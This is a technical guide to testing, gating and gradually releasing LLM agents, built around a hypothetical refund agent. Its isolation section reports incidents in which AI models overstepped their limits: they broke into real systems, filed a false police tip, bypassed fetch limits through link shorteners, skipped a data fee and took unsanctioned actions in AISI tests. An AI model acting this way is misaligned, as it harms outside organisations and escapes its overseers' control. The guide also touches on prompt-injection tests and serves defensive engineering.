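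Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap for 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. Every model answered every question six times, and the strictest score is the chance that four tries at all four versions, 16 in total, are correct. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. These are the results for three models, one of them at two settings:

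| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest reasoning effort tested | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The first two rows matter most for a release. If a company lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to save money, the model's single-try accuracy would fall by 3 points and its consistency by 18. Consistency is the stricter score and makes the change easier to see, although its margin of error is 4 to 7 points, compared with about 2 for single-try accuracy.

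Errors were not independent here either. If they were, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 tries right on 70% of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. One run is enough to find the questions a model always gets wrong, but only repeated runs reliably find those it sometimes gets wrong.

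Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so ordinary requests would produce fewer errors. The models answered in a single turn without tools, and the results don't show how errors build up over an agent's steps.

### AgentAssay's savings

*AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's testing framework, is appealing because all these runs are expensive. Bhardwaj claims that sequential testing reduces the number of trials by 78%, that the framework has 86% power to detect changes in behaviour that pass/fail tests miss entirely, and that using all its methods together brings savings of 100%. The experiments tested five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 trials costing $227 in total.

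Most of the trials (5,250) measured how the models differed in cost, speed and length of output. The experiment behind the main claims compared five test methods using four of the models, and repeated each comparison 25 times. The agents passed every run in this experiment, and Bhardwaj states that "no pass-rate regression occurred", so there was no fall in quality for any method to detect.

The 78% saving is what the method achieves with an agent that never fails. Wald's test stopped after 22 trials every time, compared with 100 for the fixed test, and the results table reports 22 ± 0. This happens when no run fails, because the score then falls by the same amount each time and always reaches the limit after the same number of runs. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the test in the previous example would need about 54 runs, and a saving of around half is more realistic.

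The 86% comes from a method called behavioural fingerprinting, which reduces each trace to 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what it cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed. This is useful because the success rate can miss changes in behaviour. If the refund agent stopped reading the policy but still paid the right amounts, its fingerprint would change but its success rate would not. But the fingerprint would also change if the agent began writing longer apologies, so a change is a reason to read some traces but not a reason to block a release.

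Power normally means the share of real regressions that a test detects. Bhardwaj introduced no regressions in this experiment, and says that tests with deliberate ones are still in preparation. The 86% therefore measures sensitivity to any change in behaviour, good or bad, and 0% is the result that pass/fail tests should give when nothing has got worse. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for power. Fingerprinting has 86% in the table but 79% elsewhere, and the full system has 94% in one place and 98% in another. The agents' tasks were also small. GPT-5.2 used an average of 112 tokens (pieces of words) per trial, far fewer than an agent that reads an order and a policy before it acts.

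The claimed 100% savings depend on the full system reusing stored traces instead of running new trials. Stored traces can show which tools the old version used or whether it ever broke a rule, but, like the stored replies in a replayed run, they can't show what a new model or prompt will do. Bhardwaj acknowledges this limit in a theorem, which states that comparing versions requires traces from the new one, and in a table that lists regression testing as impossible offline.

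Two of the framework's other savings rely on similar assumptions. One runs most trials on a cheaper model whose behaviour correlates with the real model's, but Commey found in experiments that the same prompt edit can hurt one model but not another. The other uses earlier results to give the sequential test a head start, which assumes that the candidate resembles the previous version. If it doesn't, Bhardwaj calculates that the false-alarm rate could reach 37% in the worst case, instead of 5%.

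Reusing the baseline's traces can halve the number of new runs, but to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the shop would still have to run the candidate 215 times.

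## Which tests run when, and how test runs are kept isolated

A comparison that takes 215 runs of each version is too slow and expensive to repeat whenever a developer saves a change. Teams therefore run cheap tests often and expensive ones seldom. The shop could arrange its tests in four stages:

| Stage | What the shop tests | What the result decides | Who can override a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
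| Every commit | The code around the model, with 200 checks that never call a model | Whether the change can merge | Nobody; the developer fixes the code or, with a reviewer's approval, the check |
| A change to the prompt, tools or model | The new configuration, on 30 tasks run three times each | Whether the change can merge | The agent's owner, except on safety checks |
| Every night | The merged version, on 150 tasks run three times each | Whether someone must investigate before the next release | The engineer on duty, who records the reason |
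| Before a release | Candidate and baseline, on 250 tasks run twice each | Whether the candidate can receive its first live requests | The agent's owner; on safety checks, the head of payments, and only if the test itself is faulty |

### Checks that never call a model

The checks that run on every commit cover ordinary code, such as the function that passes the refund amount from the model's request to the payment service. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a suite for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its 225 checks test, for example, whether the code recalculates prices correctly and blocks dishes that contain an allergen. They finish in 2.39 seconds with no model calls, while one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The researchers group the checks by the part of the agent they test, and a fall in any group's pass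 rate blocks the merge. A group with no tests counts as uncovered, not as having a 100% pass rate.

Such checks miss a lot. The ordering agent had a rule against placing an order before the customer confirmed it, and a batch of fixes made the rule too strict. In about half of the exchanges during that period, the customer confirmed but the agent placed no order. The suite had no tests for that part of the agent, so the fault went undetected until human reviewers found it. Zhang and colleagues also reintroduced two bugs from the project's history, and no check failed. Even where tests exist, a pass means only that the code still behaves as it did when the team saved the baseline, and that behavior may have been wrong.

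### A deleted instruction

A change to the prompt, tools or model needs tests with the real model. An Anthropic course shows how to set these up for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The tests use real tasks from recent work. They run every night and whenever a developer proposes a change to those instructions or related settings.

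The course's example is an insurer whose customers can check a claim online. One line in the insurer's CLAUDE.md forbids logging request or response bodies, because they may hold personal data. In a test task, Claude Code has to add debug logging to the code that reports a claim's status, and five checks grade the result.

A developer then deletes that line while trimming CLAUDE.md to keep it under a page. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep any field labelled as personal data out of the logs. Without it, however, Claude Code logs the whole response in the test, including an unlabelled free-text field, which in the made-up claim contains a customer's name and phone number. Four checks pass, including the insurer's own privacy script. The fifth looks for response bodies in the log, so it fails and blocks the merge, and the developer restores the line.

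The run triggered by the proposed change catches this fault before the merge, whereas the nightly run would have found it only afterward.

The course's script attempts each task once, which is weak evidence when results vary. *AgentDevel* (2026) proposes basing the gate on *flips*, the tasks that passed under the old version and fail under the new one. This is better than comparing totals, but it also needs repeated runs. If an unchanged agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 30 tasks, one run per version will produce an average of 2.7 flips by chance (30 × 0.9 × 0.1). With three runs per version, the shop could block a change when any task goes from three passes to three failures. An unchanged agent would trigger this rule about 2% of the time. A prompt that always makes the agent refund $40 for the discounted scarf would trigger it whenever the baseline had passed that task three times.

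### Every night and before a release

The nightly tests run on changes that have already merged. They can reveal problems caused by two edits that are harmless separately but not together, or by an unannounced change from the model's provider. Anthropic's example script also installs the newest version of Claude Code on every run, so a test may start failing overnight because the code that controls the model has changed. The script should record the version it installs.

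*AgentLens* describes a working pipeline that has nightly and weekly modes and compares each new run side by side with an earlier *anchor* run. If a team compared each release only with the previous one and tolerated a 2-point loss each time, quality could fall by 10 points over five releases without any release failing. Comparing against an anchor several releases old would expose the decline.

The full set of tests runs before a release. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* lists five steps in order: collect the code, prompts, settings and test data; build the agent and run its unit tests; evaluate its behaviour; scan it for security problems; and deploy it. The security scan checks for vulnerability to prompt injection and for excessive permissions. In the shop, it might find that the refund agent's account can also read stored card numbers.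 Behavioural tests would probably miss this, because a well-behaved agent never uses the extra permission.

Both designs come from vendor guidance. AWS builds its pipeline from its own paid services, and Anthropic's course teaches customers to use Anthropic's product. Neither source gives a measurement of how many bad releases its design stops.

### What the stages cost

Suppose a whole-task run costs the shop 10 cents, including grading. Its monthly budget might look like this:

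| Stage | Agent runs each time | Cost each time | Times a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | 0 | $0 | 440 | $0 |
| Change to the prompt, tools or model | 90 | $9 | 40 | $360 |
| Every night | 450 | $45 | 30 | $1,350 |
| Before a release | 1,000 | $100 | 4 | $400 |
| Total | | | | $2,110 |

The nightly set accounts for almost two-thirds of the cost because it runs whether or not anything has changed. Running it weekly would save about $1,170 a month, but a provider's change could go unnoticed for a week. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, the original plan with nightly runs would cost $105,500 a month. The shop would then have to cut the nightly set first.

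Time also limits what can run at each stage. If every run took 73 seconds and the shop ran ten at once, the set for a prompt change would take 11 minutes, the nightly set 55 minutes and the full set about two hours. A developer might wait 11 minutes for a merge but not two hours. Staff time adds to the cost. Reading 40 traces before a release takes two hours at three minutes each. At $40 an hour, that is $80, nearly as much as the runs cost.

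### Blocking and advisory gates

A blocking gate stops a change until the result improves or someone with authority overrides the gate. An advisory gate reports the result and lets the change continue. The shop might block on refund amounts, policy violations, leaks of personal data and obedience to hostile instructions, and treat tone and message length as advisory. A new test can start as advisory until the team knows how often it fails when nothing is wrong with the change.

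AWS advises setting thresholds at the baseline's current level and tightening them as the agent's record improves. Taken literally, this would block an unchanged agent about half the time, because random variation is as likely to lower its next score as to raise it. The threshold needs to be below the baseline by the largest acceptable drop in score. Bhardwaj's gate refers inconclusive results to a person, along with any candidate that passes every test when the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour.

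Safety checks need their own gates because an average can hide a serious failure. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the ordering agent's defence against malicious input, 12 of the 19 defence tests failed, a drop of 63 points, but the average over all 238 tests fell by only 5. Five other faults, each confined to one part of the agent, lowered the average by 2 to 6 points and the affected group of tests by 25 to 91. The small change in the average is the useful result. The large drops are unsurprising because the researchers chose the faults themselves and wrote each group of tests to check the part they broke.

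The average score can rise even when a new version introduces a serious failure. If a new prompt fixes six impolite replies in the shop's 250 tasks but makes the agent obey the gift note on three others, refunding $500 each time, the score rises by three tasks even though anyone can now steal from the shop. The insurer's test suite could hide a failure in the same way if the team lowered the pass threshold. Anthropic requires every test to pass in its example but says that a suite of 20 to 50 tests may use a lower threshold. A 95% threshold on 20 tests allows one failure, so the change that leaked a phone number would have merged.

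*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a gate that requires each candidate to meet several thresholds relative to the latest baseline. On two sets of support tickets, prompts altered to break policy cut the share of replies that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both. It also blocked a subtler alteration that cut the share by only 2 points on one set. A gate that strict is practical only if the measure barely varies between runs of the same version.

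Someone outside the team that made a change should decide whether to override a failed safety gate. In Anthropic's course, the team that owns a configuration change approves it. This is reasonable for changes in tone, but for safety it lets people waive failures in their own work.

A perfect safety score can also be misleading. An agent that obeys instructions in gift notes in 6% of runs would still pass 50 out of 50 test runs about one time in 20. Limiting the refund amount in the refund tool's code is a stronger protection, and a test that doesn't call a model can confirm on every commit that the limit still works.

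### Keeping a test from touching the real world

A test of the refund agent must let it request refunds, or there is nothing to grade. If the test agent has the shop's real payment key, each of the 21,100 runs in the monthly plan above may send money to a real customer. Isolation means running the agent where its actions have no effect outside the test.

The shop needs several layers of isolation because any one of them can fail. The test agent gets its own credentials, which the real payment service rejects. It uses a fake payment service and a disposable copy of the order database. The test machines have no network route to the production systems, and a firewall blocks every outside address except the model provider's. If a developer pastes the real payment address into a test by mistake, the firewall should block the request, and if it doesn't, the payment service should reject the test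 credentials.

Each run also needs a clean state. When Zhang and colleagues reused one running copy of their agent across rounds of tests, an order from one round remained in the next and made other tests fail. The failures looked like effects of the faults they were studying, and they discovered the mistake only by running the unaltered agent twice. In Anthropic's course, a script starts every test from a fresh copy of the project and discards the copy afterwards. The script also deletes the tests from that copy so the agent can't read how it will be graded. It does the grading with files saved before any run began.

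Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets stricter rules for organisations that test its models' hacking skills with safeguards reduced. The test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside the environment. Before every evaluation, testers must verify the isolation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a workaround. A monitor must watch the run and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted limits.

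Anthropic doesn't require this of ordinary customers, and its own course is looser. The course's script keeps the key on the machine where Claude Code edits and runs code, so code the agent writes could read it. A team whose agent can run code would do well to follow the stricter rule.

Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic learned this from four incidents examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been led to believe they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's preliminary analysis, the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. A false statement about the environment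 can therefore make an isolation failure more dangerous.

These incidents also took a long time to find. One happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August, after an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Test agents on real websites

Anthropic found other problems when it widened its search. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact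 minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The best-documented case occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October. Detection and notification took 81 days in total. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

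Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The police tip seems to have a simpler cause, since an agent told to carry out tasks on random live pages will eventually reach a form with real consequences. Claude could have submitted the form harmlessly on a saved copy of the page. Nothing in the test limited the damage, though the spam label did.

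Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how many runs were affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often these workarounds happen. Anthropic says its new monitoring tool blocked every case that the company described, but it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tool works reliably. The suspension is sensible because blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones.

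### What isolation costs in realism

Some testers had deliberately left internet access on. They wanted a realistic picture of what the models could do, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also deliberately enabled access when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

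One reason to test against real services is that fake ones are usually more predictable and go out of date. If a shop's payment company starts to require a reason code with every refund and the shop's fake service doesn't, the agent will pass every isolated test and fail on every real refund. Another reason is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are in a test.

These losses are small for the shop. Its agent has only three tools, and a nightly job that doesn't use a model can send the same harmless requests to the fake and to the payment company's own test service, then report any difference in the replies. An agent that browses the web loses much more, because saved pages can't reproduce the changing layouts, pop-ups and errors of live sites.

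Letting such an agent read live pages but not submit anything is a compromise that still carries some risk, because reading can do harm too. In one of the October cases, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The link shorteners show that a limit inside the fetching tool isn't enough either, so the firewall has to check the final address of every request. With a short list of permitted sites and a monitor that can end the run, some live reading is probably worth the risk. Tests that involve payments, messages or forms should stay isolated, even though the shop then has to learn from live requests how its agent copes with real customers.

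## Exposing a new version gradually

A release can pass every test in isolation and still behave unexpectedly in the shop, because the tests used a fake payment service and messages the team had invented or copied. Alenezi cites an interview study titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". Teams learn how a new release behaves in production by increasing its exposure in steps. Here, release 42 of the refund agent is the baseline and release 43 is the candidate.

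| | Shadow run | Canary release | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the candidate's work | Only the team | A small share of customers | A larger share, often half, chosen at random |
| What can go wrong | An action meant to be fake takes effect | A few customers get wrong refunds, or one action harms everyone | Many customers get the worse version |
| What the team can measure | What the candidate decides on real requests | Errors, cost and the real effects of its actions | Differences in what customers do, such as complaining or buying again |

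Teams use a canary to decide whether it is safe to continue a rollout and an A/B test to decide which version is better, though both send real customers to the candidate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that safety-critical networks begin with shadow runs, move to live traffic only once the team has bounded the risk, and be fully deployed after the team has tested its monitoring and rollback.

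### Shadow runs and faked actions

A shadow run is simple for software that only gives advice, because an answer nobody sees changes nothing outside the software. The system copies each live request to the candidate and stores the answer without showing it to anyone. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in healthcare and clinical research. The model runs beside the existing workflow, and at first nobody acts on its outputs, so the team can check their accuracy and safety without putting patients at risk. Limited rollouts follow, with stopping criteria set beforehand, and the team tracks errors, time per task, user satisfaction, safety incidents and near misses. Zhou's worked case is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

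The refund agent also sends money and messages, and in a shadow run it must do neither. The controlling code therefore has to intercept those requests and return an invented result. From that point the candidate's run departs from reality, as in this example:

| Moment | Release 42, serving the customer | Release 43, in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks to return the scarf | Reads the order and the policy | Reads the order and the policy |
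| The agent requests a $30 refund | The payment service rejects it because the card has expired | A fake service confirms it |
| The agent writes to the customer | Offers store credit | Promises $30 on the card |
| The customer replies, "Store credit is fine" | Issues the credit | Gets a reply to an offer it never made |

A better fake could check for expired cards. No fake can supply the reply that this customer would have written to release 43.

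Reading from the real database can also mislead the candidate, release 43. If it looks up the order again after its fake refund, the database may show no refund, and the candidate may try again. Or the database may show the refund that release 42 has just paid, and the candidate may mistake that refund for its own. The shop can record fake refunds in a temporary copy of the order and have the candidate read that copy instead of the original. The run is then internally consistent, but it doesn't match what happened to the customer.

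The shop can avoid the problem by stopping the shadow run at the first action that would have an effect. It can still grade the request, and for this agent the amount requested is most of what matters. The shop can also give the candidate the real history from release 42 before each step and compare only the next request. Every decision then starts from real events, but mistakes never build on each other as they would in a full run. However, a full run may soon have little in common with the live one, as Gonuguntla's experiment with switched models suggests.

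Even an agent that mainly reads can be hard to run in parallel. Datadog, a monitoring software company, has an agent called Bits that investigates faults in its customers' computer systems. Datadog tried to evaluate Bits by rerunning live investigations, but the systems changed in the meantime, and once the underlying signals expired, nobody could replay the investigations at all. The company built an offline system for replaying realistic scenarios instead. The shop can reduce this problem by starting both releases on each request at the same moment, at about twice the model cost.

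In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what shadow runs add to earlier tests. They repeatedly upgraded a simulated robot arm's skills, testing each new version first in a sandbox and then in shadow beside the active version. The sandbox caught 60% of the regressions that these two stages detected, and only the shadow stage caught the other 40%. The sandbox never revealed unstable retrying, which depended on the running system's timing. Removing the shadow stage raised the share of activated versions that behaved unsafely from 0% to 6.2%, while the arm's success rate barely changed. Qin and colleagues calculated that result from recorded runs, and a partial rerun agreed to within 2 points.

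The "live" arm was simulated and the researchers planted the faulty versions, so the 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to an agent that talks to customers. The unstable retrying is better evidence, because more sandbox testing would not have found that kind of fault.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

In a canary release, the new version deals with real payments and replies from real customers. The digital bank Nubank starts new versions of its support agent at 1–5% of traffic, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026).

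Suppose the refund agent handles 50,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's conversation. A 1% canary receives 500 a day. After six days, release 43 has handled 3,000 sessions without a serious failure, such as paying a stranger or revealing someone's address. If its true rate of serious failures is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean sessions is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and smaller for any higher rate, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. For *n* clean sessions, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

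A rate of 0.1% would mean 50 serious failures a day at full release. Ruling out rarer failures takes much longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures at full release | Clean sessions needed | Time at 1% | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 a day | 300 | Under a day | Under a day |
| 0.1% | 50 a day | 3,000 | 6 days | Under a day |
| 0.01% | 5 a day | 30,000 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 0.001% | 1 every two days | 300,000 | 600 days | 60 days |

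If release 43 fails once in 10,000 sessions, the six-day canary has only a 26% chance of showing even one failure. The shop would probably widen the release and then have five serious failures a day. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions would take six days at full traffic, and by then every customer is exposed. A canary can't protect anyone from harms that rare, so the shop has to prevent them by limiting what the agent can do.

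Ordinary quality is much easier to check. The shop already has a precise estimate of release 42's success rate, so it needs about 2,070 graded sessions from the canary to detect a fall from 90% to 88%. The canary supplies these in just over four days.

Commey advises exposing a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while watching speed, error rates and user feedback. For this shop, that means 2,500 to 10,000 sessions. If no serious failure appears, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 0.12% after 2,500 sessions and 0.03% after 10,000. A larger share of traffic reaches a given bound sooner, but puts the same number of sessions at risk. A smaller share exposes fewer sessions before anyone notices a failure. If serious failures take two days to come to light, a 1% canary handles another 1,000 sessions before then, and a 10% canary another 10,000.

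The bound also assumes that the shop detects every failure. If its graders catch only half of them, 3,000 sessions with no detected failures give a bound of 0.2%. Repeat customers also weaken the evidence, as repeated runs of one test task do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about several cases from one user's session. If 1,500 customers have two sessions each, and a fault depends on something about the customer's account, the second session adds little and the bound is again closer to 0.2%. The season matters too, since a canary in early December includes few of the gift returns that arrive in January.

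### One action can harm everyone

A 1% share limits how many sessions go wrong, but not how much damage each one does. A wrong $10 refund in the canary harms one account. If the agent can delete records from the shared order database, a single canary session can harm every customer, including the 99% still on release 42. In Chawla and Koul's example, a trading agent mistakenly sold $190,000 of shares in one conversation.

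*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends matching the canary to what the agent can do. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that changes records or starts work in other systems, the paper suggests a shadow run or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution. A team can also limit a canary by the users it serves, the tools it may call, the number of calls, the data it may read, its running time and its budget.

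In the shop, about 200 of the canary's 500 daily sessions might end in a refund, averaging $35 each, for a total of $7,000. A $10,000 daily limit on the canary's total refunds would not interfere with normal work. It would also cap the possible loss in a day, which limiting the canary's share of traffic does not. Like the limit on a single refund, it belongs in the refund tool's code.

Some harms are unacceptable even once. A single message containing another customer's address is a breach, and deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone. The refund agent doesn't need to delete anything, so the shop can withhold permission to delete, both during the canary and afterwards.

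### Raising permissions in steps

The shop can increase the agent's permissions gradually, just as it increases its traffic:

| Permission | What release 43 may do | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up orders and recommend a decision | Whether it understands requests and the policy |
| Propose | Prepare a refund that a clerk approves or rejects | How often a clerk has to correct it |
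| Act within limits | Refund up to $50 itself, and propose anything larger | What happens after its own payments |
| Act alone | Refund any amount the policy allows, with checks afterwards | How it handles large and unusual refunds |

*AURA* (2026) describes a system whose agents look for faults in large recommender systems and suggest fixes. The agents stay near the bottom of this ramp. They have read-only access to production data, they write code in an isolated copy of the repository, and a named person owns every change that ships. Engineers can dismiss a suggestion, and they trusted the findings because they could check them. A clerk at the shop likewise needs to see the order, the amount paid and the relevant rule next to each proposed refund, because a clerk who sees only "Approve $40?" may guess.

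Approvals are also easy to overrate as evidence. Datadog lets teams start by approving Bits's actions and widen its limits as it learns from repeated approvals. After 20 approvals in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the canary. A clerk who has seen 200 correct refunds may also approve the next one without reading it. To check for this, the shop could add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the clerks reject.

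Checking 200 refunds a day at a minute each takes over three hours and costs about $133 at $40 an hour, which is cheap for a canary. At full traffic it would cost 100 times as much, so reviewers can't keep approving every refund, but they could keep approving the few largest permanently.

A new release shouldn't automatically inherit all the permissions that an older one earned. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes sorting changes by risk before evaluation, so that a team can't lower its requirements after seeing good results. In its example, rewording is low impact, changing memory retrieval is medium, and changing financial workflows is high. But sorting by the kind of edit can understate the risk. The shop's original fault came from deleting a sentence from the prompt, which would have counted as rewording. It is safer to sort by what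 the agent can do, which puts nearly every change to a refund agent in the high-impact group.

The shop should raise traffic and permissions separately. If it moved release 43 from 1% to 10% of customers and also let the release issue refunds without approval, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in complaints. Unchecked refunds would also reach up to ten times as many customers as at 1%.

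### Keeping each customer on one version

A canary can split traffic by message, session or customer. If it splits by message, the agent could promise a refund under release 42 and refuse it under release 43 in the same conversation. Splitting by session makes this problem milder but doesn't remove it, because customers come back about earlier promises. Assigning each customer to one release avoids the problem in both cases.

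The usual method is to apply a hash function to each customer's identifier, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The shop could reduce the number to a value from 0 to 99 and send only customers with the value 0 to release 43. It should add each experiment's name to the identifier before hashing, because otherwise the same 1% of customers would test every new release.

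InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (November 2026) describes Datadog's Online Experiments, a commercial feature in preview that compares versions of an agent on live traffic as well as on prepared datasets. According to Datadog's *Experiments*, the tool hashes a stable identifier that the team supplies for each user, which keeps the user on one version across sessions and devices. The team chooses a main measure and adds guardrail measures to catch unintended harm. For an agent, the measures can include estimated cost, tokens used and a custom quality score, all taken from completed traces. The team should therefore count unfinished runs separately, because a version that never finishes its hardest tasks could otherwise look cheap and accurate.

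When a company uses its own software to assign users to versions, Datadog excludes anyone who appears in both. Frequent customers have the most chances to end up in both, so if the software doesn't keep each user on one version, the remaining data will contain too few of them. A large number of exclusions is a reason to fix the assignment before interpreting the results.

Datadog also lets teams assign versions by organisation rather than by customer, which suits an office assistant whose users share projects. When an agent spends hours on one piece of code, the team should at least keep the whole task on one version, because the result of a run that switched halfway couldn't be attributed to either version.

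Shared memory can distort a comparison even when the assignment is perfect. Suppose both releases of the refund agent share a store of tips about unusual cases. Release 43 wrongly notes that gift-card purchases qualify for a cash refund, and release 42 reads the tip and makes the same mistake. Both releases get worse, so the measured difference between them shrinks and release 43 looks harmless. A good tip from release 43 would also help release 42, hiding the new release's advantage. The shop can give each release its own copy of the memory, starting from the same snapshot, and decide afterwards which notes to keep.

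Other shared resources have similar effects. If release 43 hands more cases to staff, release 42's customers wait longer in the same queue, so the baseline's satisfaction score falls too. Separate queues during the test would prevent this, although a small shop may not have enough staff to run them.

### Late and misleading results

A release that refunded $40 for every $30 purchase could get higher satisfaction scores and fewer complaints than the correct one, because customers rarely complain about being refunded too much. It would then look better in an A/B test on either measure, so the shop needs a guardrail that compares each refund with the amount the customer paid.

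Many live requests have no known correct answer, so teams often rely on an LLM judge to assess quality. More traffic does not correct a judge that is biased towards the candidate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* shows this in a simulation of 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, with each update equally likely to be helpful or harmful. When the evaluator was optimistic enough, a gate that relied on it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 observations per measure. About three series would have contained no harmful update by chance, so the gate seems to have failed nearly every time it could. A second gate estimated the bias from a separate sample checked by a trusted procedure. It accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 observations it also rejected between a quarter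 and half of the helpful ones.

The simulation used invented numbers and no real agent, but the shop's judge could have the same problem if, say, it scored release 43 higher for its longer apologies. Having staff grade a random sample of sessions from both releases would reveal the bias.

Some outcomes also take time to appear. A customer may notice a missing refund only on the next bank statement. If complaints arrive evenly over the ten days after a session, then at the end of a six-day canary the average session is three days old and only 30% of the eventual complaints have come in. A candidate as bad as release 42 would therefore seem to cause 70% fewer complaints when compared with release 42's complete record from last month.

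The fair comparison is with customers whom release 42 served in the same six days, and it counts complaints made within ten days of each session for both groups. The shop must therefore wait ten days after the last session for the full count. The six days in the earlier calculation are enough only for failures that the shop can detect immediately.

### Conditions for stopping

A team that decides what counts as a bad result after seeing the numbers can always find a reason to continue. The shop could write down these rules before release 43 serves anyone:

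| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above the amount paid, or another customer's data in a message | One confirmed case | The engineer on duty stops the canary |
| Total refunds by the canary | $10,000 in a day | The refund tool refuses further payments, and staff take over |
| Share of sessions handed to staff | A sequential test shows it is above release 42's by more than 3 points | The engineer on duty stops the canary |
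| Grading | Under 95% of sessions graded by the next morning | The share stays at 1% |
| Six days with no stop, and ten more for complaints | Every other limit met | The share rises to 10% |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests further triggers for agents, including alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls. An abnormal pattern may be harmless, so the shop might pause the canary and read the traces before deciding.

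The engineer on duty needs the authority to stop the canary without asking the agent's owner, who may be keen to finish the release. Stopping sends new sessions back to release 42. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording both versions, the start and end times, the number of sessions exposed, the measurements, any alerts and the reason for stopping. The candidate must not change during the canary, or the results will come from a mixture of versions.

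A team that checks the results every day needs a sequential test rather than an ordinary confidence interval, as with tests before a release. Datadog offers both sequential and fixed-sample analysis. Fixed limits, such as $10,000 a day, don't need a statistical test. Daily checks for a serious failure also don't invalidate the 0.1% bound, because the canary must still complete all 3,000 sessions without a serious failure.

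The one-failure rule works only if the baseline almost never fails in that way. If release 42 also has a serious failure once every 3,000 sessions, an equally good release 43 would be stopped 63% of the time. The shop should find out release 42's rate before the canary starts. If it is that high, release 42 is causing about 17 serious failures a day, and the shop should tighten the limits on both releases before testing either further.

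## Stopping an agent and undoing a release

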